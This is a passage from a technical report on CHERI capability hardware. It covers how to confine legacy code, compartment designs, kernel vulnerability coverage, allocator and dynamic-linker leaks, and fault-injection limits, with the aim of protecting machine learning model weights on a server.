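A pure-capability kernel still has authority over the whole machine, but a faulty pointer inside it can normally reach only one object. The malformed packet in the example would cause a trap in the network stack, and probably a kernel crash. An attacker who manages to run code in the kernel by another route could still read every process. Dividing the kernel into compartments would limit that attacker, but the CHERI Alliance describes this as research, with an early prototype in CheriBSD. The pure-capability kernel also does not yet have temporal safety.

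CheriBSD releases before 24.05 ran pure-capability programs on a hybrid kernel by default, so a user who had converted every program still depended on a kernel written mostly with integer pointers. The 24.05 release made the pure-capability kernel the default on Morello (CheriBSD 2024). According to the release notes, developers have studied its performance less than the hybrid kernel's.

Linux is further behind, and most machine learning servers run Linux. The CHERI Alliance compares Morello Linux's hybrid kernel to running 64-bit programs on a 32-bit kernel, which is possible but undesirable, and hopes that hybrid kernels will eventually become unnecessary. The only robust pure-capability prototype it describes is for Linux without an MMU, which would not suit a server that relies on separate processes. The programming guide by Watson and colleagues lists CHERI Linux as having a pure-capability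 kernel with spatial safety. The Alliance's account is more specific about what is missing, so an operator planning a Linux server today should probably assume a hybrid kernel.

A hypervisor raises the same problem one level below the kernel, since it has authority over the kernels it hosts. The Alliance reports that KVM, Linux's hypervisor, supports only ordinary Arm guests on Morello, while CheriBSD's hypervisor can run pure-capability guests.

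### One closed library

Suppose a team has converted its whole server except for one essential library, which the vendor supplies only as a legacy binary. The linker will not combine this library with a pure-capability program. The team has three ways to keep using it.

The simplest option is to build the whole program for the legacy or hybrid ABI. The library then links normally, but every other component loses its automatic protection, including components that were ready for conversion. The team can mark selected pointers as capabilities, but Richardson argues that robust spatial safety must also cover the pointers that the compiler and linker create. The program also loses the heap temporal safety that CheriBSD provides for CheriABI processes. This is a lot to give up for one library when conversion can take so little work. Richardson ported large programs such as PostgreSQL and WebKit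 by changing fewer than 0.1% of their source lines.

The team can instead move the library into its own process. The server remains pure-capability code and communicates with the library through messages or shared memory. A bug in the library can then expose only what the server sends it and whatever else its process is allowed to open. But Watson and colleagues criticise multi-process designs because messages between processes are slow, memory can be shared only in whole pages, and programmers find the model awkward. The server also has to treat the library's replies as hostile input. If the library needs the plaintext weights, they have to be in its process, where any bad read can reach them.

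With a translation layer, the library stays in the server's process and a wrapper converts every call. When the server calls the library, the wrapper extracts the address from each capability, drops the bounds, and rewrites any structure that contains pointers so that each pointer occupies 8 bytes. When the library returns, the wrapper has to turn integer addresses back into capabilities by deriving them from one wide enough to cover anything the library might return. The wrapper therefore becomes part of the trusted computing base.

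If an attacker controls the library and returns the address of the weights as the address of a result, a wrapper that doesn't check the address will produce a valid capability to the weights and hand it to the server. The server might then send the weights to the attacker as the result. To prevent this, the wrapper needs a record of which objects the library may return and how large each one is. It must also clear unused registers before each call, because they may still contain capabilities. Watson and colleagues changed the compiler's calling convention for this reason when they built compartments.

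A wrapper also weakens temporal safety. Revocation finds old pointers by their tags, so it misses the library's copies, which are untagged integers. If the library keeps an address after the server frees the object, it can use that address to read whatever the allocator puts there next.

Even a perfect wrapper does not restrict the library's own loads and stores. They go through the DDC, so if the DDC covers the whole process, a buggy library can read the weights without calling the wrapper. The wrapper still solves the compatibility problem, and the rest of the server keeps its protection against its own bugs.

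If the library doesn't need the weights, a separate process is the safest of the three. If it does, none of them protects the weights from the library's own bugs, but a separate process still keeps the library from reading the server's other secrets, such as encryption keys or users' requests.

### Do unmodified binaries gain nothing?

With an unrestricted DDC, CHERI does not protect an unmodified binary from its own memory errors. An overflow in such a binary reads or overwrites the same memory on a CHERI processor as on an ordinary one. The CheriBSD guide states that hybrid ABI packages gain no memory protection, but this does not mean that unmodified binaries gain nothing from CHERI in other cases.

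The claim is false for errors in other code that has authority over the binary's memory. A legacy program is safer on a pure-capability kernel than on a hybrid one, because a spatial error in the network stack cannot expose the program's data as easily. FreeBSD users may get this benefit without recompiling their programs. The first goal in CHERI Alliance's *New InnovateUK-funded project to merge CHERI support into FreeBSD* is a spatially safe kernel that supports ordinary FreeBSD programs as well as CheriBSD ones. The project is aiming for the FreeBSD release due in December 2027.

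An unmodified program also benefits when it calls a converted library, as in the designers' example of the browser and its image decoder. It benefits indirectly from other converted programs on the same machine, because an attacker who cannot break into a converted `sshd` has one fewer route into that machine.

Without recompilation, CHERI can limit the effects of errors in the binary itself only if other software gives the binary a DDC that covers less than the whole address space.

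## Confining legacy code to a bounded region

A legacy image decoder needs access only to its own instructions, stack, heap and global variables within the server's process. If trusted code narrows the DDC to that memory before the decoder runs, any load or store the decoder attempts elsewhere will trap, even if the decoder has not been recompiled. The PCC can limit its instruction fetches in the same way. This is the strongest protection hybrid operation offers against unconverted code, but the program must enter and leave the region without giving the decoder wider authority.

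### One call, step by step

The server from the previous section holds 8 GiB of weights at address 0x4000000000 and runs a legacy decoder in the same process. The operator gives the decoder 64 MiB for data, from 0x10000000 to 0x14000000, and 4 MiB for code directly above it.

To set the bounds, trusted start-up code derives two capabilities from a wider one. The first covers the 64 MiB, permits loads and stores, and will go into the DDC. The second covers the 4 MiB, permits instruction fetches, and will go into the PCC. The CHERI-RISC-V alignment formula requires the bounds of a 64 MiB region to fall on multiples of 128 KiB, as these do. The DDC has only one lower and one upper limit, so all the data the decoder reaches through integer addresses, including its stack, must lie in one contiguous block. *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities* (Kressel, Lefeuvre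 and Olivier, 2023) describes a system for Morello in which a linker script arranges this at build time. Each compartment also gets a private allocator that draws only on its own block.

The server can install the narrow DDC itself before jumping to the decoder, but something has to restore the wide DDC on return without the decoder ever holding a copy it could use. Kressel and colleagues use a switcher for this, a small trusted routine whose code and data no compartment can reach. Each compartment has one sealed capability that it can use only to jump to the switcher's entry point. The server saves its registers and stack pointer, loads the arguments and makes that jump. The switcher stores the server's DDC and return address on the server's stack and creates a sealed capability for the stored pair. It then installs the decoder's DDC and stack and jumps to a trampoline, a few instructions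 inside the region that call the decoder.

The server can pass numbers to the decoder in ordinary registers. It cannot pass the uploaded image's address the same way, because the image lies outside the region and the decoder's integer loads cannot reach it. The server can copy the image into the region and pass the copy's integer address, which works with an unmodified binary. Or it can pass a capability with bounds around the image, which avoids the copy but requires editing the decoder's source code to use the capability.

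When the decoder finishes, an ordinary return instruction passes control back to the trampoline. The trampoline jumps through the sealed capability that the switcher created, and the processor resumes the server at the stored address. The server's code then restores its DDC, stack pointer and registers. An attacker who controls the decoder can choose when to return, but cannot change the return address or use the server's DDC for anything else.

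As with a translation wrapper, trusted code must also clear every register that doesn't carry an argument on entry, and every register that doesn't carry a result on return. In the compartments that Watson and colleagues built in 2015, a complete call and return took 632 cycles, of which the kernel spent 143 clearing registers. Dedicated clearing instructions would have saved about 135 cycles.

With the registers clear and no usable capability stored inside the region, the decoder can reach only its own 68 MiB, even if an attacker runs capability instructions there.

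### Outside and inside the region

Suppose a malicious image overflows a heap buffer in the decoder and overwrites a function pointer next to it. The attack works as it would on an ordinary processor, and the attacker now controls the decoder. A load from 0x4000000000 still traps because the address lies outside the DDC, and a jump into the server's code traps because it lies outside the PCC. These bounds protect the weights and everything else outside the region from the decoder.

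The bounds do not protect anything inside the region from the decoder's own errors. An attacker who exploits one can read another user's image if it is still in the heap, or return a false result to the server. The attacker can also read the weights if the confined library needs them, as with a separate process. The bounds also do not protect the decoder from the server, because the server's wide DDC still covers the region.

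An operator can limit how much data accumulates inside the region by resetting it regularly. Watson and colleagues divided tcpdump, a tool that parses network packets, into compartments and reset them after a set number of packets or a set time. An attacker who took over a compartment could read only the traffic that had arrived since the last reset. A server could likewise erase the decoder's region after each image, but it would have to set the region up again for the next one.

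### Two designs on Morello

Kressel and colleagues built two kinds of compartment in FlexOS, a research operating system that links an application and the kernel services it needs into one address space. The two kinds differ in how they share data.

In the first design, the caller passes capabilities to a confined function. The programmer rewrites the function so that these arguments, and every pointer derived from them, are capabilities. In the second design, two compartments share a block of memory, and the DDC of each extends to cover it. The programmer marks the variables that both compartments need, and the build tools place them in that block.

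| | Capability arguments | Overlapping regions |
|---|---|---|
| Test program | Five functions of the encryption library libsodium, 11 to 141 lines each | The file system code under the database SQLite, about 5,800 lines |
| Engineering effort | 5 to 73 changed lines and at most two hours per function | Under 300 changed lines and under two days in all |
| Added running time | 0.144% to 12.2% | 119.9% |
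| Scalability | Any number of compartments | Two compartments per shared block |
| Security given up | The rest of the program can read and write the confined function's memory | Both sides can reach every shared object all the time, without separate bounds |

The running times reflect how often each program crossed a boundary more than they reflect the two designs. SQLite switched compartments 2.49 times per thousand instructions, while the highest rate in libsodium was 0.669, when only the ChaCha20 encryption function was confined. That function repeatedly calls a tiny helper, and each call had to leave the compartment. Confining all five functions, including the helper, added less overhead. Where an operator places the boundary can therefore affect running time as much as the speed of each switch does.

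On the same board, SQLite still ran 1.4 times faster in two FlexOS compartments than under ordinary Debian Linux, where each file operation enters the kernel. Some of that advantage presumably comes from FlexOS being much smaller.

The first design takes more work to apply to larger code. A capability to one element of an array cannot reach the next element, so a programmer has to rewrite any code that steps through the array. Kressel and colleagues suggest that the design suits one or a few functions. The second design also scales poorly, because a DDC can cover only contiguous memory, so three compartments cannot all share one data structure.

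Neither design works with a vendor's unmodified closed-source library. The first requires changes to the library's source code, and the second requires at least annotations and a rebuild.

### Capability-based virtual machines

In *CAP-VMs*, Sartakov, Vilanova and colleagues (2022) aimed to confine whole applications without making programmers deal with capabilities. Their capability-based virtual machine (cVM) is a bounded region that contains a program, its C library and usually a library OS, here the Linux kernel compiled as a library. Several cVMs share one address space. A trusted program called the Intravisor creates them and carries out the few operations they cannot perform alone, such as disk and network access. The Intravisor consists of about 5,200 lines of C and 100 of assembly.

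Sartakov and colleagues assume the attacker controls everything inside one cVM and can execute capability instructions there. The cVM holds sealed capabilities for calling the Intravisor and returning to it, which the attacker can inspect but not alter. It may also hold temporary capabilities to buffers that another cVM has shared. An attacker who saved one in memory could use it after the sharing ended, so the Intravisor gives cVMs no capability that permits storing other capabilities there. The attacker can keep a capability only in a register, and the system can revoke it by clearing a few registers.

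The team confined a cryptographic library separately from the Python program that called it. With 32 KB buffers, encryption ran 7% slower and decryption 12% slower than without isolation. With 16-byte buffers the overhead was about 100%, because each call did so little work. These figures come from a 100 MHz processor on programmable hardware. In a larger test with the web server nginx and the database Redis, cVMs had 20 to 40% lower median latency than Docker containers, largely because they copied the data twice instead of four times. That test ran on a RISC-V board without CHERI and used ordinary instructions in place of the capability ones, so the data paths it measured were plausible but the isolation was not enforced.

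Ferraro, Bastoni and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Security on the Edge*, moved cVMs to real CHERI hardware. They ported two pieces of networking software to Morello: DPDK, which lets a program drive a network card without going through the kernel, and F-Stack, a TCP/IP library that runs on DPDK. They changed 152 lines of F-Stack, just under 1% of its code, and some of those changes only adapted it to a newer version of FreeBSD. The team also removed the library OS, because DPDK and F-Stack need the kernel only at start-up and the extra layer would have given attackers more code to exploit.

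The tests compared two layouts. In the first, each of two cVMs contained an application and its own copy of the network software. A write took about 125 nanoseconds longer than without CHERI. These writes cross no boundary, so most of the difference probably comes from the measurement, which had to get the time from the Intravisor. In the second layout, the network software had its own cVM and applications called it from outside. This added about 200 nanoseconds per write. When two applications competed for the lock on the network software, the overhead rose to about 19,000 nanoseconds, which could be a serious problem for a busy server.

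Total bandwidth matched the version without CHERI in every case, up to 941 megabits per second. But the card had gigabit ports, so this is little evidence of how the system would perform on the much faster links in a machine learning cluster. Ferraro and colleagues tested the isolation by making applications read outside their bounds, and the processor raised the expected exceptions. They did not test whether an attacker could abuse the calls between cVMs.

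### Compared with a process or a virtual machine

Watson and colleagues timed calls into a compartment on a 100 MHz prototype. With no data to copy, an ordinary function call took 12 cycles, a call into a CHERI compartment took 632, and a call to a separate process took between 33,000 and 41,000. The compartments contained pure-capability code, but confining legacy code involves much the same steps. On Morello, Kressel and colleagues measured under 400 cycles for a typical compartment switch, and 900 to 1,000 when the necessary data was not in the processor's cache.

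| | Bounded region | Process | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of crossing | Hundreds of cycles | Tens of thousands of cycles on the 2015 prototype | No comparable figure |
| Smallest unit of sharing | One byte, through a capability | One page, commonly 4 KiB | One page |
| Trusted software | The switcher or Intravisor, the code that sets the bounds, and the kernel | The kernel, including its system-call interface | The hypervisor, behind a narrower interface |

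Sartakov and colleagues expected cVMs to be faster than virtual machines because guest kernels and hypervisors make extra copies of the data, but they did not test this.

The Intravisor's small codebase can understate how much software a cVM has to trust. Sartakov and colleagues also trust the host kernel, so a cVM adds the Intravisor to the software that a process already depends on. In return, an attacker has fewer ways to call the kernel. Regions also share caches and other processor state, and the cVM design does not address attacks through that state.

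The faster crossing matters most for components that the server calls often. If the count of 41,000 cycles carried over to Morello, it would take about 16 microseconds at 2.5 GHz. That delay is probably acceptable for a decoder that runs once per request, and a separate process is easier to implement correctly. A library that the server calls thousands of times per request is a better candidate for a bounded region.

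### Where the border fails

Confinement fails, even on hardware without flaws, if the server passes the legacy code a capability that gives more access than it needs. Suppose the decoder needs one colour table, and a programmer passes a capability to the whole session structure because it is already at hand. If that structure contains a capability to the weights, and the programmer has not removed the passed capability's permission to load other capabilities, an attacker who controls the decoder can load that one and use it to access the weights. Passing a capability to the colour table alone avoids this, but someone has to work out what each call needs.

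The DPDK port has a wide grant of this sort. Doku, Laughton and colleagues (2025) point out in *CAPIO* that the confined network software can still access all the card's control registers. Devices can read and write main memory directly, and the processor does not check those accesses against the DDC. On some devices, an attacker with access to the right register could reach all of physical memory. In *CAPIO*, the kernel grants capabilities to individual registers and keeps the dangerous registers for itself. On an ordinary Intel network card, this still cut latency by up to 46% compared with sending packets through the kernel. The driver has to use capabilities to access the registers it is granted, so an unmodified legacy driver could not benefit.

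Integer addresses returned from the region can also expose the weights, as they could with the translation wrapper. An attacker who controls the decoder can return the address of the weights instead of the address of the finished picture, and the server may then send out the weights. To prevent this, the server can take its capability for the decoder's region and set only the address to the returned number. The capability keeps the region's bounds, so a read of the weights at 0x4000000000 traps. The attacker can still point to the wrong object within the region, so the server has to treat whatever it finds there as hostile.

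Data in the region can change after the server has checked it. If another thread in the region can still run, it can replace an acceptable length with a huge one just before the server uses it. The server can prevent this by copying the data out of the region before checking it. Copying an image takes little time, but copying 8 GiB of weights would take far longer and leave a second plaintext copy to erase.

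In all these cases the decoder stays within its own authority, and the attacker tricks the server into using the server's own. A trusted program tricked in this way is called a confused deputy. The kernel is a particularly powerful deputy. Suppose the attacker asks it to write a megabyte from address 0x4000000000 to a network connection. The decoder cannot read that address, but the kernel can, and it will send the weights stored there unless it checks the address against the decoder's bounds.

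One response is to keep confined code away from such services. Watson and colleagues' modified kernel rejects system calls from any code whose PCC lacks a special permission. Sartakov and colleagues also block direct system calls. Instead, a cVM with a library OS can use 24 basic operations that the Intravisor provides, plus five for disk and network access and ten for communication between cVMs. Each operation still needs careful checks, and the list can be this short only because the library OS provides the other operating system services inside the region.

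A service can also require the caller to supply the authority for each request. Ferraro and colleagues changed F-Stack's write function to take a capability to the data instead of an integer address. The calling application can derive that capability only from memory it may already read, so it cannot pass one for the weights. Watson and colleagues put the number that identifies an open file or connection inside a sealed capability. A compartment can present this token but cannot change the number to refer to someone else's file. Legacy code cannot handle these tokens, so a programmer has to write wrapper code that stores and presents them.

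These measures establish what the caller may use, but not whether a particular use is harmless. Watson and colleagues found that their compartments stopped all but two of 29 past vulnerabilities in tcpdump. One of the two let an attacker make arbitrary requests for the names of internet addresses. The packet parser needed that lookup service for its normal work, so the researchers classed the problem as one of policy, not mechanism. A confined library that holds the weights and may send replies to users has the same problem, because an attacker who controls it can put the weights into the replies without accessing memory outside its bounds.

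## What pure-capability code leaves open

If a vendor recompiled a confined library as pure-capability code, most of the memory errors that attackers use to take over such libraries would trap. Some would not, and CHERI does not address mistakes that involve no memory error. These gaps also remain in every partial deployment, because CHERI cannot protect partly converted software better than the same software fully converted.

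### 439 kernel vulnerabilities

*Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, presented at the security conference ACSAC in 2025) estimates how many known kernel vulnerabilities a pure-capability kernel would block. The team used 101 vulnerabilities from FreeBSD, covering 11 years, and 338 from Linux. The Linux set included 100 chosen at random from those discovered in 2025 and 234 from an earlier study of how far the Rust language could protect device drivers. At least two people analysed each vulnerability by hand, and the team did not run the attacks on CHERI hardware, so the results are expert judgements.

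Li and colleagues recorded a cause and a manifestation for each vulnerability. The cause is the programmer's mistake, and the manifestation is what goes wrong when the code runs. In one FreeBSD case, the kernel measured user-supplied data and then copied it, but the user could swap in a smaller buffer between the two steps. The cause was a race condition, and the manifestation was a read past the end of the smaller buffer. CHERI doesn't prevent the race, but it traps the read. If a different race left two threads waiting for each other forever, CHERI could not help, because no pointer would leave its bounds.

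| Manifestation | Vulnerabilities | Blocked without revocation | Blocked with revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use after free | 113 | No | Yes |
| Access out of bounds | 94 | Yes | Yes |
| Use of an invalid pointer | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Access control violation | 36 | No | No |
| Use of uninitialised memory | 31 | No | No |
| Other departure from specified behaviour | 28 | No | No |
| Memory or other resource never released | 24 | No | No |
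| Processor never released | 24 | No | No |
| Double free | 14 | No | No |
| Exception or deliberate kernel panic | 14 | No | No |
| Hijacked control flow | 1 | No | No |

CHERI blocks 154 of the 439 vulnerabilities (35%) without revocation and 267 (61%) with it. The difference is the 113 use-after-free cases. Revocation matters especially for races, which often end with one thread using an object that another has freed. CHERI blocks 55 of the 68 vulnerabilities caused by races if the kernel has revocation, but only 8 if it doesn't. CheriBSD's kernel doesn't have it, so 35% is the better estimate for a kernel that an operator could run today.

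Even 35% may overstate CHERI's benefit. Many invalid pointers are null pointers, and using one on an ordinary processor often causes a page fault. CHERI replaces that fault with a different exception, but the kernel probably crashes either way. On the other hand, a simple count treats a harmless crash the same as a bug that lets an attacker read or write memory of their choice. Li and colleagues note that CHERI blocks the most severe kind of bug, which attackers use to gain control of a machine.

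The results also depend on which kernel's vulnerabilities are counted. For FreeBSD alone, CHERI blocks 27% of vulnerabilities without revocation and 44% with it. FreeBSD's list contains 26 access control violations and no invalid pointers, while the much longer Linux list contains 10 access control violations and 60 invalid pointers. Part of this difference may come from what each project chooses to register as a vulnerability.

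### The flaws that remain

Of the 172 vulnerabilities that CHERI would not block even with revocation, 62 mostly interrupt service by wasting resources, occupying the processor or causing a panic. An attacker who wants to steal data would be more interested in the 31 cases of uninitialised memory and the 36 access control violations, which together make up about 15% of the full set of vulnerabilities.

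Uninitialised memory leaks data when the kernel gives a program a block that still holds someone else's data, or returns a structure without clearing the gaps between its fields. The program then reads the old data through a valid capability and within its bounds. Access control violations also involve only valid memory accesses. In one FreeBSD case, a missing permission check let a process in a jail (an isolated part of the system) change the root directory outside the jail.

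Some pointers in CheriBSD's pure-capability kernel also have much wider bounds than they need. Drivers use a macro called `PHYS_TO_DMAP` to turn a physical address into a pointer within the kernel's map of physical memory. The macro has no information about the size of the object at that address, so the capability it returns covers all physical memory. CheriBSD's developers added a version limited to one page, but Li and colleagues found that the developers had converted only 107 of 401 uses. If an attacker could misdirect one of the other 294, the resulting pointer could reach any process's data in host memory.

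Pure-capability code also does not fully protect control flow. The compiler and linker seal function pointers and return addresses, so an attacker cannot overwrite them with an address of their choice. But an attacker who can make the program copy capabilities may be able to replace one valid sealed pointer with another, which would make the program run a valid function at the wrong time.

### Rust and the cost of conversion

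Rust prevents many memory errors through rules that its compiler checks, but developers have to rewrite existing C code to benefit. Li and colleagues compared Rust with CHERI on the 234 driver vulnerabilities from the earlier study.

| Cause | Vulnerabilities | CHERI without revocation | CHERI with revocation | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in an object's lifetime | 51 | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Missing validation of input | 44 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
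| Race conditions | 43 | 3 | 36 | 40 |
| Missing initialisation | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Missing permission checks | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All causes | 234 | 89 (38%) | 166 (70%) | 198 (84%) |

Rust does better mainly because it rules out certain mistakes, such as freeing an object twice, before the program runs. But kernel code in Rust still needs some sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over responsibility from the compiler. A mistake there can give an attacker access to all of the kernel's memory, whereas CHERI's bounds would still apply to C code with the same mistake. A developer could presumably use both, writing new drivers in Rust and recompiling the old ones for CHERI.

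Converting a kernel to pure-capability code takes much less work than rewriting it. The CheriBSD developers did most of their conversion in about seven months, from late 2020 to mid-2021. Li and colleagues counted 267 labelled commits and 16,850 lines of changes, including related work. Most drivers needed a few changed lines, and the large file system OpenZFS needed about 500.

The seven months exclude earlier work by CheriBSD's developers, who had been adding CHERI support to the kernel since late 2013. For years, the kernel ran as hybrid code that served pure-capability programs. Kernel revocation would be a further project, and Li and colleagues are not sure a practical version is possible. Kernels allocate and free memory very often, and Linux does so for every network packet. Searching for stale pointers at that rate could slow the whole machine.

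### How heap revocation works

CheriBSD can revoke capabilities to freed memory in user programs. Suppose a server frees a 64-byte object while a table elsewhere in its memory still contains a capability to it. The allocator puts the 64 bytes in quarantine and marks them in a bitmap. The system periodically sweeps the process's memory and registers, checks each capability against the bitmap, and clears the tag of any that points into quarantined memory, including the one in the table. The allocator can then reuse the 64 bytes, because no valid capability to the old object remains.

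Early versions stopped every thread for the whole sweep, but newer versions do most of the work while the program runs. If a thread tries to load a capability from a page the sweep has not yet reached, the processor raises a fault so the system can check the page first. The system still has to pause all threads briefly to inspect their registers, and it has to wait for system calls that hold the program's capabilities to finish.

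Revocation stops a stale pointer from reaching a new object, but the program can still use the freed object through that pointer until the next sweep. In *CHERI under Fault Injection*, Schreyer (2026) freed an object on an emulated CHERI processor and then successfully called a function through the old capability. The same call trapped after a sweep. In the nginx tests described earlier, some information leaked between the free and the sweep.

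Heap revocation also doesn't cover the stack. When a function returns, the program reuses its part of the stack almost immediately, and a quarantine there would be too slow. If the function stored a capability to a local variable elsewhere, that capability stays valid and can later reach another function's data. Capabilities to static data have the same problem if the kernel unloads a module and reuses its memory.

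### When the allocator makes the mistake

A program's memory allocator sets the bounds of each heap pointer, so a mistake in it can remove protection from otherwise sound pure-capability code. Bramley, Jacob and colleagues (2023), in *Picking a CHERI Allocator*, demonstrated this with a simple allocator that takes one 64 GiB region and hands out consecutive pieces. Its `malloc` compiled and ran as pure-capability code without changes. But each pointer kept the bounds of the whole region, so a program that allocated one byte could read every other object on that heap. The allocator needed extra code to narrow the bounds.

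The team then tried five attacks on the allocators available for CheriBSD 22.12, an early release. Only one allocator, a recent version of snmalloc, resisted all five. CheriBSD's default allocator, jemalloc, failed three:

- A program shrank a block to one byte, enlarged it again and recovered the data that the smaller bounds should have put out of reach.
- A program gave up permission to write to a block, asked the allocator to resize it and got the permission back.
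- A program freed a block, asked for another of the same size and received the same memory with its old contents.

In the first two cases, the allocator derived the new pointer from a wide capability of its own instead of the narrower one the program passed to it. An allocator can prevent this by clearing the surplus memory when it shrinks a block, and by never returning more permissions than it received. Allocators generally need more adaptation than other programs. Excluding the two smallest allocators, developers changed an average of 2.31% of the source lines, compared with 0.026% in an earlier port of a desktop environment.

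These results describe CheriBSD before heap revocation became part of its normal protection. Quarantine now delays the reuse of freed memory, so the third attack should no longer work in its original form. But quarantine doesn't erase the old contents, and Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues could still recover capabilities from reused memory (*A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, 2026). Revocation shouldn't affect the two resizing faults, because the program never frees the block.

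### A malicious library in its own compartment

Guzairov and colleagues tested whether compartments can contain a library that is hostile from the start, for example because someone tampered with it before installation. CheriBSD has an experimental feature called c18n (short for "compartmentalization") that places each shared library of a pure-capability program in its own compartment. Each library gets a separate stack and should reach only the code and data it needs. A library's limits depend entirely on which capabilities it can obtain, not on a narrow DDC as in the hybrid regions of the previous section.

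The attacker in this study can already run any code inside one library. The library can call ordinary shared functions, including those that allocate memory or load other libraries. The researchers excluded attacks that make system calls directly or read the process's memory through special files. They found four sources of capabilities that the library should not have been able to obtain.

| Source of the leak | Cause | Morello Linux | CheriBSD with c18n and revocation | Repair |
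|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | Earlier function calls leave capabilities on a shared stack | Leaks | Protected | A separate stack for each compartment |
| Dynamic linker | The handle for a loaded library leads to the linker's internal records | Leaks | Leaks | Seal the handle |
| Reused heap memory | The allocator does not erase old capabilities | Leaks | Leaks | Clear freed memory, or give untrusted code its own allocator |
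| Freed heap memory | The library keeps a pointer that remains valid after reuse | Leaks | Protected | Revocation |

The dynamic linker loads libraries while a program runs, so it needs wide access to all of them. When a program opens a library, the linker returns a handle, which the program is supposed to treat as an opaque token and pass back in later requests. On both systems the handle was a pointer to the linker's own records, which contain capabilities to every loaded library and to the main program.

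A single leak of this kind can expose a lot of memory, because a library that obtains one capability can read the memory it covers, collect any capabilities stored there and do the same with those. Guzairov and colleagues wrote a program that automates this search. On CheriBSD, with each library in its own compartment, they used the linker's handle to recover a private key that the main program had generated with OpenSSL.

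The demonstration was easier than a real theft might be. The researchers used a debugger to find roughly where the key was, and the key was stored as text with a recognisable header. They think an attacker could also find a key in raw binary form, but with more effort.

Among the proposed repairs, clearing every freed block takes time, and separate allocators use more memory. Sealing the linker's handle adds less overhead, but the linker must keep the capability that unseals it away from other code. A sample program for Morello Linux sealed its secret correctly but left the sealing capability on the stack, where a malicious library found it and unsealed the secret.

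Guzairov and colleagues blame the leaks on operating systems, compilers and dynamic linkers rather than the CHERI architecture. Their results support this, since CheriBSD stopped two of the four leaks on the same hardware with better software. They also acknowledge that c18n is unfinished. CheriBSD's July 2026 release, six months after the paper, still carried the warning that its library compartments are not intended to be secure. For now, an operator who needs to contain a hostile library should therefore run it in a separate process, where a leaked capability does not reach the server's private memory.

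### Why a proof of encapsulation still holds

*Morello-Cerise* (Hammond, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof that Morello's architecture supports secure encapsulation, which means that a component can protect its data even from unknown code running on the same processor. The stolen private key seems at first to contradict this proof.

The two results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions about what the untrusted code receives. In the proof's example, trusted code has a variable that untrusted code must not read or change. According to Guzairov and colleagues, the programmer in this setting can withhold the dynamic linker and the allocator from the untrusted code. If no capability leads from the untrusted code to the variable, the hardware prevents that code from creating one. On CheriBSD, the malicious library requested and received a handle from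 the linker that led to the rest of the program, without creating a capability itself.

The older proof in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* (Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), described in the background section, has a similar limit. Its guarantee ends when control passes to another security domain, such as through a sealed capability. A call from a compartment into the linker is presumably such a transfer, so the proof does not cover what the library may hold when the call returns.

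To prove that a compartment on CheriBSD is secure, someone would also have to verify the linker, the allocator and any other trusted code that the compartment can call. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, the 2022 proof also assumes that no external debugger is active and that software has disabled certain privileged instructions for creating capabilities. The proof models a single sequence of instructions and leaves the effects of several processors sharing memory to later work.

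### Side channels and physical faults

CHERI checks whether an instruction may access an address, but an attacker can sometimes learn a secret without accessing it. For example, two compartments on one processor may share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. By timing its own loads, one compartment can tell which parts of the cache the other has used, and may be able to work out which entries of an encryption table the other looked up. CHERI's checks don't prevent this because every load stays within its bounds. The Morello proofs cannot rule out such side channels because the architecture specifies what each instruction does and leaves its timing and power use to the chip's designers.

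Physical faults can defeat CHERI's checks. An attacker may disturb a chip's voltage or clock, or aim a laser or electromagnetic pulse at it, to change a stored bit or make the processor skip an operation. CHERI's designers explicitly exclude physical attacks from their threat model. In her July 2026 master's thesis at KTH, written with Ericsson, Schreyer examined how few faults an attacker would need against pure-capability code.

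She modified an emulator of a CHERI-RISC-V processor so that it could flip chosen bits or skip the check on a store instruction. The bit flips had these results:

| Attack | Bit flips needed | Data changed by the faults |
|---|---|---|
| Write past the end of a buffer | 1 | Bounds |
| Change a neighbouring variable | 1 | Bounds |
| Redirect a function's return | 1 or 2 | Bounds, and in one version a tag |
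| Use an object after revocation | 1 | Revocation bitmap |

In one test, a 16-byte buffer lay next to a variable that decided whether a user had access. A single flipped bit widened the buffer's bounds. The program then wrote a seventeenth byte, which changed the variable and gave the user access. In the revocation test, Schreyer cleared the bit that marked an object as freed. The next sweep left the stale capability valid, and the allocator gave the same memory to a new object. The stale capability could then reach the new object's data.

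Skipping a check also allowed an overflow, but the number of faults needed depended on the distance between the buffer and the attacker's target. When the two were adjacent, skipping one check was enough to redirect a function's return.

CHERI still made some attacks harder. Schreyer tried to port a published attack on the file server ProFTPD but did not complete it. The attack overwrites a long series of variables and pointers, and because capabilities are wider than ordinary pointers, the data no longer fitted into the space available on a 64-bit system. On a 32-bit system, the attack would still have needed to restore the tags of at least eight capabilities, each with a separate fault.

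These fault counts are minimums. The emulator always changed exactly the intended bit at the right moment, while a real laser or voltage pulse may miss the moment or also disturb neighbouring bits. The thesis shows what a successful fault would achieve, but not how often an attacker would succeed. Attackers can also cause some faults remotely through software. Rowhammer, for example, flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby rows of memory, although Schreyer considers such methods often less precise than a laser or electromagnetic pulse.

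Error-correcting memory could repair single flipped bits in the tags and the revocation bitmap. An authentication code, a short cryptographic checksum, could reveal changes to a capability's bounds or permissions. Neither would stop an attack that skips a check, because the stored data remains correct. Schreyer proposes repeating security-critical checks so that an attacker would have to disrupt each one.

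## Which parts of a machine learning server would probably stay legacy

On a machine learning server, different organisations write the kernel, the accelerator software, the framework and the program that answers requests, and each decides whether to convert its own part to CHERI. Suppose an operator runs one on Linux, with accelerators from an outside vendor, and wants CHERI to protect a large model's weights.

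The CHERI hardware available in 2026 appears to consist of evaluation boards, such as Morello, and designs that a chip maker would still have to manufacture, such as the Codasip X730 core. CTSRD-CHERI's *CHERI Frequently Asked Questions* lists Morello as the only system-on-chip with a CHERI-extended processor, and *CHERI with a Linux on top* (Edge, 2025) describes the X730. None of these is a server processor, so any account of what the operator would run is a forecast.

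### Six tests for conversion

Six questions help to predict whether a component will become pure-capability code:

- Is its source code available?
- Who can recompile it and support the result?
- Does it generate machine code while it runs?
- Does it treat pointers as numbers?
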